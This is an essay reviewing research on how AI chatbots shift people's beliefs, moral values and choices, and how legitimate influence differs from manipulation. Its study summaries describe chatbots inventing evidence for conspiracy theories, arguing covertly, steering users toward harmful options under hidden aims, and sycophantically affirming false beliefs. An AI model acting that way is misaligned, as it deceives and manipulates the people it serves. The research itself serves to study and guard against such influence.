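*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, 11.9 points up and 12.9 down, so its safeguards made little difference.

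One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After the chatbot supplied invented evidence, the figure rose to 99 per cent. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and it fell to 10 per cent. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory believed it, on average, 5.8 points less after the correction than at the start.

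In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief when it promoted conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but it still reduced belief by 11 points when it argued against them. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, it relied less on false claims, whose share of its arguments for conspiracy theories dropped from 23 to 6 per cent. Belief still rose a little overall, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements if it picks suggestive facts and leaves out the context.

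Newer models varied widely when researchers told them to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, whichever model they talked to.

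These experiments can't show how long a false belief would have lasted, because the researchers corrected it straight away. The participants were also undecided about the theory they named, and committed believers or sceptics may be harder to persuade.

### Policy attitudes

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss the topic on which the chatbot will try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with the usual commercial features, and registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

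In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary version of the chatbot. During the final survey, people in one of these two groups also each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to changes in support of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

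The covert arguments often didn't reach participants. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40 per cent had still never seen basic income mentioned.

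Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for the people it reached, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

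People in the covert group were also slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more users. But Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a company determined to influence its users might have a larger effect.

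### Values

A person can come to support a basic income because they now think it would work, without caring more about poverty. Two experiments in 2026 were designed to measure values more directly.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

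The ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were at 6.8 when 47 of the participants returned 14 to 16 days later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. The difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, though Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks.

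The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The steady average for the other acts isn't enough to rule it out, because drifts in high and low ratings could cancel out. The comparison conversations also avoided morality, so some of the change might come from merely discussing the act. And since people rated the same acts each time, some may have remembered their previous answers.

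The experiment also measured how people judged particular acts, but it had only weak and inconsistent effects on how severely they would punish those acts. Someone who judges one manager more leniently may still value fairness as much as before.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether conversations with ordinary models, given no instructions to persuade, change people's general priorities. In each of three rounds, 200 US adults read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote advice for the person facing it and completed part of a standard values questionnaire. In one dilemma, the writer was considering a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The models were instructed to help them reason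 without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The questionnaire describes people with different aims and asks how much the reader resembles each one, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues calculated

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers things like security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each multiplier is the number of questions on that group of values. Someone who averaged 4.2 on the personal questions and 4.6 on the social ones would score −0.4, about where the participants started.

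After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than in the group that only read. The increase came mainly from self-enhancement. Personal aims gained weight relative to concern for others, which people rated much the same as before. In the third round, with a new dilemma and no AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared.

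All three models moved people in the same direction, though none had instructions to favour any value. The cause is unclear. People who rated their model more highly did not move significantly further. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time on the dilemma may account for part of the shift.

### Choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either financial scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario described a user's needs and listed one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might look cheap but require a subscription that eventually exceeded the user's budget. People rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

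One assistant was neutral. A second had a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people switched.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
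| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Financial, to the good option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional, to the good option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for how often participants switched to a harmful option in financial decisions, 62.3 per cent with the hidden aim and 35.8 per cent with the neutral assistant. Those figures would reduce the gap from 33 percentage points to about 27. In either case the tactics added almost nothing, so someone who wanted to misuse an assistant like this would need no knowledge of psychology.

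About 87 per cent of people found the assistant helpful when it had a hidden aim but used no tactics. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent of them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 29 per cent of people whose assistant also used tactics.

Nobody in this experiment spent real money or faced a real quarrel. The scenarios specified what participants needed, so they were judging which option suited a goal set by someone else. An assistant could change their ratings by misleading them about the trackers, without changing what they wanted from a tracker. Participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen the same option a week later.

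### Claude in ordinary use

Researchers set up all of these conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. By "values" they mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

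A conversation can push someone in any of these three directions. The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrates them with a user who asks Claude whether their partner is being manipulative:

- *Reality distortion* could occur if Claude agrees without asking any questions, because the user may come to misread the relationship.
- *Value judgement distortion* could occur if Claude tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, when the user's own values might rank them the other way.
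- *Action distortion* could occur if Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, though they might never have written it themselves.

Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the conversations for their potential to distort perceptions of reality, value judgements and actions. It found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 per cent of them, or about 1 in 1,300. The Decoder reports rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the researchers, says the vast majority of conversations had no meaningful potential for distortion. But at the 0.076 per cent rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

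The risk was much higher in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

The most common kind of reality distortion in these conversations was Claude emphatically agreeing with something the user already believed, such as that relatives or officials were spying on them. Claude seldom invented falsehoods. Users typically asked for Claude's value judgements ("am I wrong?") and rarely disputed them.

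These rates measure the potential for distortion rather than whether it occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare Claude to a doctor, who could mislead a patient about their health but may never do so. A single transcript seldom reveals what a user values or what they did next. Signs that distortion had occurred were rarer, appearing in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. The researchers detected none for value judgements. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who don't notice the distortion, or who never return to complain, leave no sign of it.

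In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, so training on ratings might encourage them. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, perhaps because those users often expressed regret. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because both the models and the people who leave ratings may have changed.

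### Users who feel more capable

Daily users gave a more positive account in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of whom work at Google, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices. Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. They said it helped them get tasks done, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer said it helped them deal with institutions, but one parent had learned enough about autism to judge whether clinicians were worth listening to.

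Some users said AI had changed who they were. Rhonda, a business owner, credited it with bringing out "a version of me that I need to be". Her chatbot had once failed to produce a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it. Others worried about what they were losing. Travis, who used AI to analyse data at work, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb".

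People with less stable lives reported the largest gains and used AI for more intimate problems. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family, consulted a chatbot about her grief, her diet and her relationship. She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired.

Sharma and colleagues might well have counted some of Angela's conversations as potentially disempowering, whereas she believes they transformed her life. Her approval isn't enough to show who is right, because most of the Claude users who had acted on distorted beliefs, in some cases by ending a relationship, expressed no regret either. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of a good relationship may describe it the same way as someone who has escaped a bad one. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. They also recruited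 people who already used AI every day, which would exclude anyone who had tried it and found it useless.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave their chatbots different instructions, used different comparisons and stopped measuring at different times.

| Experiment | Chatbot's instructions | Comparison | Last measurement of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Argue for or against a conspiracy theory | The opposite argument | Straight after, before any correction |
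| Velez and colleagues, covert | Work in arguments when they fit | The same chatbot without the instruction | After eight weeks of use |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Argue against the person's view | A chat about autumn | Straight after |
| Teng and colleagues | Change a moral rating | Non-moral chats with the same people | 14 to 16 days |
| Rahman and colleagues | Help without recommending | A fixed AI-written text | After one more task |
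| Sabour and colleagues | Steer towards a harmful option | A neutral assistant | Straight after |

The assistants with a hidden aim changed many people's choices, but eight weeks of covert argument in the field experiment had little effect. Both were covert, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference. Users of the assistants with a hidden aim had come to discuss the decision the assistant was trying to influence, while users in the field experiment were usually asking about something else.

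A side test by Velez and colleagues supports this explanation. In the first four weeks, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work when the person is already discussing the subject, and its effect can last at least a few weeks.

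This makes the field experiment more reassuring about politics than about private life. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which elections or voting came up in only about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude, so a chatbot would have few chances to influence voters. But people do ask chatbots what to do about their relationships, health and careers. Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for distortion in those conversations, and no experiment discussed here tested whether a chatbot could persuade participants about such decisions in their own lives.

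The two studies of values may also be compatible. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts two weeks later, and people can remember what they concluded about a case. Rahman and colleagues asked about general aims after a fresh dilemma, when the earlier conversation may no longer have been on people's minds. Their models also were not instructed to change anyone's view. A short conversation might therefore leave a lasting opinion about one manager but only briefly change what someone cares about in general. Testing this would require asking the same people both kinds of question over the same period.

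None of these studies tracked people's general values over months of ordinary AI use and compared them with those of people who used no AI. Every group in the eight-week experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results isolate the effect of the covert instruction but can't show how chatbot use itself affected participants. No study tested a system that had learned to change people because doing so would earn it better ratings. Researchers gave the persuasive chatbots their aims. Claude was trained partly on human feedback, but without a comparison group, its conversations can't show whether that training changed what anyone wanted.

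## How should an AI help someone who does not yet know what they want?

Many people in the chatbot experiments had a leaning before the conversation began, so researchers could measure how far it moved. A student choosing between nursing and teaching, or a patient choosing between two treatments she first heard of last week, may have no leaning. An assistant designed to defer to them has no preference to defer to yet, and every way of helping affects the preference that forms. The student will think about salaries if the assistant asks about them, but she may settle on whatever a friend mentioned last if it stays silent.

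People already take such decisions to AI. FE News' *Why We Need Better Evidence* describes young people going straight to ChatGPT to explore careers. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect that people may consult assistants when choosing life goals, which could influence who they want to become.

### How pairwise choices become a ranking

A system can learn what someone wants by offering two options at a time. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, is a standard way to turn the answers into a ranking. It gives each option a utility u and assumes that the person picks option a over option b with probability

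P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b))).

If two options have equal utility, the probability that the person chooses option a is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as a's utility rises further above the other's. A program looks for the utilities that make the person's answers most likely, then ranks the options by utility. Reward models for chatbots usually learn from raters' comparisons in the same way.

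Suppose the student's utility for nursing is 0.4 higher than her utility for teaching. She picks nursing 60 per cent of the time, so it ranks first. If the question mentions school holidays and this lowers the gap by 0.8, to −0.4, she picks nursing only 40 per cent of the time and teaching ranks first. Kühberger found a larger shift when researchers described outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved.

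The same wording would hardly affect someone with a strong preference. If the gap were 3, she would pick nursing 95 per cent of the time with the neutral question and 90 per cent with the one about holidays. Framing therefore affects the ranking most when the person is undecided.

If the program asks both questions equally often and pools the answers, it gets 50 per cent and concludes that she is indifferent, even though she has a preference under each wording. The formula treats all her inconsistency as random variation around one fixed gap, so it can't represent a preference that depends on what she has just been asked to consider.

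### Training people to answer as the algorithm expects

When a formula for predicting people's preferences fits their answers poorly, researchers usually change the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers instead. Participants compared short paths through a delivery game in which a van loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

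A person could judge a path by the points collected along it or by the quality of the driver's decisions. Suppose each move loses a point and each coin gains one. One van makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves towards it and finds no coins, for −3. The first van has more points so far, but the second has driven better, because the first now needs six more moves than the second to reach the destination. An algorithm that assumes people are counting points will misinterpret the preferences of anyone who is judging the driver's decisions.

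Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other:

- They displayed each path's score under the chosen standard. With about 40 people in each group, this clearly shifted answers towards either standard. It wouldn't work in practice, because calculating the scores requires knowing the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn.
- They taught people to calculate the score themselves. This also worked for both standards, with ten people in each group. When people learned the method in one game and then judged paths in another, only the simpler standard, counting points, carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder one tired people out.
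- They changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one new question moved people significantly towards a standard it wasn't designed to promote.

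In most of these comparisons, programs that learned from the steered answers more often found a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. But people trained to count points and tested in the same game gave less useful answers than people without that training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aren't trying to change what people want, only how people express it. That distinction makes sense in their game, because they taught participants what coins, moves and destinations were worth before asking for comparisons. Nobody has given the student similar values for comparing careers. If an assistant asks her which career has better immediate outcomes, the question may give her a reason to care about immediate outcomes, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences would suggest. The method is therefore better suited to paid raters who know what counts as good than to someone who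 is still working that out.

### Judgements that change between sessions

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how steady people's answers are when nobody is trying to steer them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

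On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who considered more of the facts changed their answers more often, so some of those who looked least consistent may have been considering the most facts.

People were harder to predict when their answers, and how they seemed to weigh the facts, were less stable. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

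Some of that difference would appear even if nobody's views had changed, because no model can predict an answer given at random. Better evidence of real change is that, for three of the four sessions the researchers used for training, models for the unstable group became less accurate as more time passed since training.

Even the steadier people changed in one way, coming to rely more on the facts they considered most important. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut. The researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they want systems to ask people for their reasons too.

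### Learning alongside the person

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* describes a machine that helps people who learn what they like by trying things. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options whose payoffs the player doesn't know. In each round, the person requests an option, and the machine provides either that option or another. She finds out how much she likes what she got, but the machine observes only her requests.

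An assistant that always orders the lunch its user has requested most often may keep her from learning what she likes. She might have one bad curry, go back to soup and never request curry again, even though she would usually enjoy it more. The assistant would then wrongly infer from her requests that she prefers soup.

A better assistant has the person try every option from time to time, but less and less often. The paper proves that if she requests whatever has been best so far more often than anything else, some assistant can reduce bad choices to a vanishing share of the total over time. In one version, the assistant decides each time whether to choose for her or let her choose. After training, it first gave her a range of experiences, then watched her choose, and finally kept providing what she seemed to like best.

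In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, one type of learner picked the option with the best results so far 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. A machine that modelled this learning correctly increased her total by about two rewards over the 50 rounds, while one that assumed she already knew her preferences reduced it by about four.

Someone who sticks with an option after a good result and switches after a bad one learns poorly alone, but she can be easier to help than a better learner because the machine can infer from her next request exactly how the last round went. With ideal help, she can do as well as the best possible learner. For a real assistant, this suggests that asking "how was it?" after a trial may be more useful than asking for a careful ranking beforehand.

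An AI that learns what people like by having them try different options protects them from settling too early on something they happened to try first, but it sometimes gives them things they didn't ask for. This design assumes that their tastes are fixed but unknown. If trying curry gives someone a taste for it, however, the AI has helped shape her preferences by choosing what she tried. The design also needs choices that people can easily repeat. A student could spend a week with a nurse and another in a classroom, but a patient can't try surgery and then undo it.

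All the people in these tests were simulated. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to people who avoid risk. The robot can observe the rewards, and it uses what it knows about the person's risk aversion to keep that aversion from affecting the team's choices. That helps if the caution is a mistake, but a patient who avoids a risky treatment may be expressing something she cares about.

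### Asking in several ways and showing the disagreement

An assistant could put the same career choice to a student in several ways and show her where her answers differ. It might tell her that she leans towards nursing when she thinks about the work and towards teaching when she thinks about the hours. She could then decide how much the hours matter to her, a decision that a program would make for her if it simply averaged her answers.

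*Moral Change or Noise?* suggests pointing out inconsistencies to people who seem to deliberate in a complex way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under several standards, because each can reveal something different. For example, a person who compares outcomes will say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while a person who compares decisions may say that buying the ticket was a mistake.

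This keeps an accident of wording from settling the matter, but it takes time and may tire or unsettle the person. She might also resolve the conflict arbitrarily just to seem consistent. Neither group tested whether people who see their own contradictions make choices they are happier with. The nearest evidence is Kühberger's example of a framing effect that disappeared once the description of the sure option included both numbers.

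### Keeping options open

An assistant can help a student who is undecided between two careers keep both open, by suggesting courses that count towards both or finding out whether she can defer a place. It can also suggest options she hasn't thought of.

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested suggestions of this kind on 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each named a real decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked for at least seven minutes with an AI version of themselves that was 30 years older, spoke in a copy of their voice and had taken one of the two paths. Others talked with a future self for each path, and a third group also talked with one who had taken a path the system invented, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought the decision over without AI.

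In the group with three future selves, eight of 40 people (20 per cent) ended up choosing a new third option, compared with one of 37 (2.7 per cent) in the control group. The system may have shown these eight something they wanted. But the control group didn't receive a new option, and the future self presented it at its best, so the experiment can't separate the value of the option from the effect of its favourable presentation.

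Showing people both sides may protect them from a push in one direction, but it can still change their choice. After meeting a future self for each of their two options, 34 per cent of participants switched, compared with 11 per cent of the control group. Meeting only one future self had smaller effects, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The future selves reduced people's sense of conflict about the decision no more than private reflection did. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows whether those who switched acted on their new choice or were glad of it. Keeping options open also has risks, since the student may lose a place while she explores and a patient's illness may progress.

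### Questioning without recommending

An assistant can also help people think without giving its own opinions. *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026) reports that guided reflection with AI improved value clarity, authenticity and sense of agency in a study of 111 Chinese university students. However, people can feel clearer about their values without having reached the values they would have found alone.

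In a larger trial, young American adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, answering the same questions either in an online journal or in conversation with an agent based on GPT-4o. The two groups wrote roughly the same amount. In the main study, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options.

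*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations to find out why. The agent was instructed to ask gently challenging questions and not to validate everything automatically, but it challenged people in about 1 per cent of its turns and praised or reassured them in about half. However, people who received more praise did no worse than others after the researchers adjusted for how doubtful they had been at the start.

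Asking people to decide was the only behaviour that reliably predicted doubt. The form asked for each decision once, while the agent usually asked again if someone hesitated. For example, if a person wanted to combine two strategies, the agent asked which one they would realistically try first. Just over half of these repeated requests produced a commitment, but people worded those commitments less firmly than any others. Nearly half of the agent's requests for a decision also contained praise, often for one of the options, so its questions were less neutral than they looked.

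People who received more requests to decide reported more doubt after the four days, though not a month later. The requests may have caused the doubt, or people who were already unsure may have attracted more requests. Nepal and colleagues adjusted for earlier doubt but say they can't rule out the second explanation. They recommend limiting how often an agent asks for a decision and letting it accept "I don't know".

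Whether the extra doubt was harmful depends on the person. The programme aimed to help people commit, and by that standard the agent did worse than a form that costs almost nothing to run. But a student about to commit to the wrong career might benefit from some doubt. Questioning protects people from a machine's opinion about how they should live, but it may leave them without information or a decision when they need one.

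### Advising outright

People often want an answer, and most say they follow the one they get. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in the UK to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 60 per cent of the control group. The control group's figure suggests that some people will report following almost any suggestion.

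Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had done what the chatbot suggested. Yet receiving personal advice lowered well-being for a time, and at the follow-up those who had received it were no better or worse off than people who had chatted about hobbies. The advice was rarely unsafe, so dangerous suggestions are unlikely to explain the result. One conversation may be too little to change a person's well-being, even if it improves a decision.

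Advice had less effect in an experiment with real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it. People rated the AI's advice as more convincing and of higher quality than the human advice, but average donations didn't differ significantly between the groups (£25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none).

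The AI's recommendations may explain this. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to the user's point of view. It affirmed the user's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

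An AI adviser that defers to stated preferences is unlikely to impose its own values on someone who has made up her mind, but it may do less to protect someone who hasn't. If a student mentions nursing first because her aunt is a nurse, an adviser that builds on that remark could turn a passing thought into a plan. Direct advice saves people effort and can supply facts they lack, which matters most when they have to decide quickly, as some patients do. Such advice is easier to check if the adviser separates those facts from its guess about what the person values.

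### Later satisfaction and regret

None of these trials checked months later whether people were glad of their choices. Some other studies have measured regret or satisfaction sooner. In a data-analysis task, *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) found that people regretted relying on guidance from AI (median rating 5) more than guidance from an expert or a group of analysts (median rating 2). But they had no personal stake in the answer, so this is weak evidence about regret over a career.

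*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) used an investment task to compare an AI that builds on a person's own plan with one that recommends trades. Participants rated their satisfaction with their decisions, then rated it again after seeing how their portfolio had performed over two years. This lets people see the consequences of their decisions sooner, but they may regret a sensible investment because it was unlucky.

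A trial now under way in Kenya should provide much better evidence. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes the trial, in which about 4,000 young jobseekers receive career guidance from an AI tool, a human mentor, both or neither. For half of those with the AI tool, its support ends with a recommendation. The other half also have a conversation in which the AI encourages them to act on the recommendation and helps them plan. The trial runs until July 2027, and its main measurements come six to nine months after the guidance.

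One of those measurements is how well each person's job matches the preferences they stated before the trial. This prevents the AI from scoring well by persuading people to like whatever job they get. But it has the same weakness as the initial-reward rule, because a jobseeker who discovers a love of carpentry could count as badly matched.

Baier will also measure regret and whether people stay in their jobs. If the guidance makes people try harder at first but they later regret it and leave, she will take this as a sign that it persuaded rather than informed them. The carpenter's discovery would count as a success by these measures, but they can fail to detect successful persuasion. Someone who adapts to whatever job the AI steers her into, as Aneri would have adapted to the police, may stay for years and regret nothing.

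## How can legitimate influence be told from manipulation, and what do current rules demand?

People may never regret a change they were manipulated into, so their satisfaction does not show that the influence was legitimate. It also matters what the developers trained the system to achieve and how the system brought about the change. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers use several tests, and two hypothetical cases show where those tests fail.

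An AI piano tutor teaches a ten-year-old girl whose parents signed her up. Its makers want children to love music, and they train it to get pupils to practise more. It detects that she hums film scores, so it adds one to her next lesson without saying why. A year later, she plays for pleasure.

A companion app talks to a lonely man every evening. Its makers train it to keep people talking. They tell him so when he signs up, and warn him that it may say it misses him. Nobody at the company wants users to become dependent, but the app learns to sound hurt whenever he logs off. A year later he has stopped seeing his friends, and he calls the app the best thing in his life.

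Most people would approve of the tutor and object to the companion. The table shows whether each case has the feature that counts as a sign of manipulation under a given test.

| Sign of manipulation | Tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| The objective rewards changing the person | Yes | Yes |
| The makers intend the change | Yes | No |
| The influence is hidden | Yes | No |
| The influence bypasses reasoning | Yes | Yes |
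| The change harms the person | No | Disputed |
| The person rejects the change afterwards | No | No |

### Where each test fails

Engineers can check for an influence incentive before release, without studying users. But this test doesn't separate legitimate influence from manipulation. A music tutor rewarded for how much a pupil practises has an incentive to make the pupil love music, and a companion rewarded for how long a user talks has an incentive to make the user dependent. The test can also miss dependence. If developers reward a companion only for accurate answers, a clingy version and a plain one would score equally well. Some of the best policies then leave the user's preferences alone, so there is no influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition, even if training happens to produce the clingy version.

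People weigh intent heavily when they judge one another, but by that standard we would condemn the tutor's makers and clear the companion's. One could instead test for intent in the system by checking whether the app would still sound hurt if that no longer kept the man talking. Højmark and colleagues' technique of changing what a model believes about its grader might be adapted for this test. The tutor would probably fail it too, because it would drop the film score if the music didn't make the girl practise.

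Hidden influence is worrying because people can't resist what they don't notice. But good teachers often choose a piece to get a pupil interested without saying so, and disclosure protects people less than one might hope. In the eight-week experiment with a political chatbot, one open conversation moved people's views about ten times as far as the covert arguments did, partly because it contained much more argument.

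A strict ban on bypassing reasoning would rule out most of what a music teacher does, because a child comes to love music by hearing it, not through argument. A looser version allows appeals to feeling as long as the feeling fits the facts. The tutor passes because the film score really is stirring, and the companion fails because it has no evident hurt to express. This version handles the two cases best, but a system could meet it and still manipulate someone with true statements. For example, the companion could point out to him every night that it is awake at three in the morning and his friends are not.

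Deciding whether the companion harms the man requires choosing a standard, because he used to value his friends and now doesn't miss them. Gabriel and colleagues offer one that doesn't depend on how happy he is: relationships with assistants should preserve autonomy and shouldn't rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. People can still disagree about what counts as "unwarranted". Harm can also occur without manipulation, as when the tutor sets too many scales and the girl strains her wrist. And the companion could manipulate the man for his own good, by inventing a story that frightens him out of smoking.

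### Why later approval can't settle the matter

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a change is easy and takes their judgement seriously, but successful manipulation also makes people glad, so their answers can't reliably distinguish it from legitimate influence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app manipulates 20 per cent of its users, and that 90 per cent of the rest approve of how it has changed them. How much a user's approval reveals depends on how skilful the manipulation is:

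| Manipulated users who approve | Probability of manipulation, given approval | Probability of manipulation, given disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 64% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 22% | 2% |

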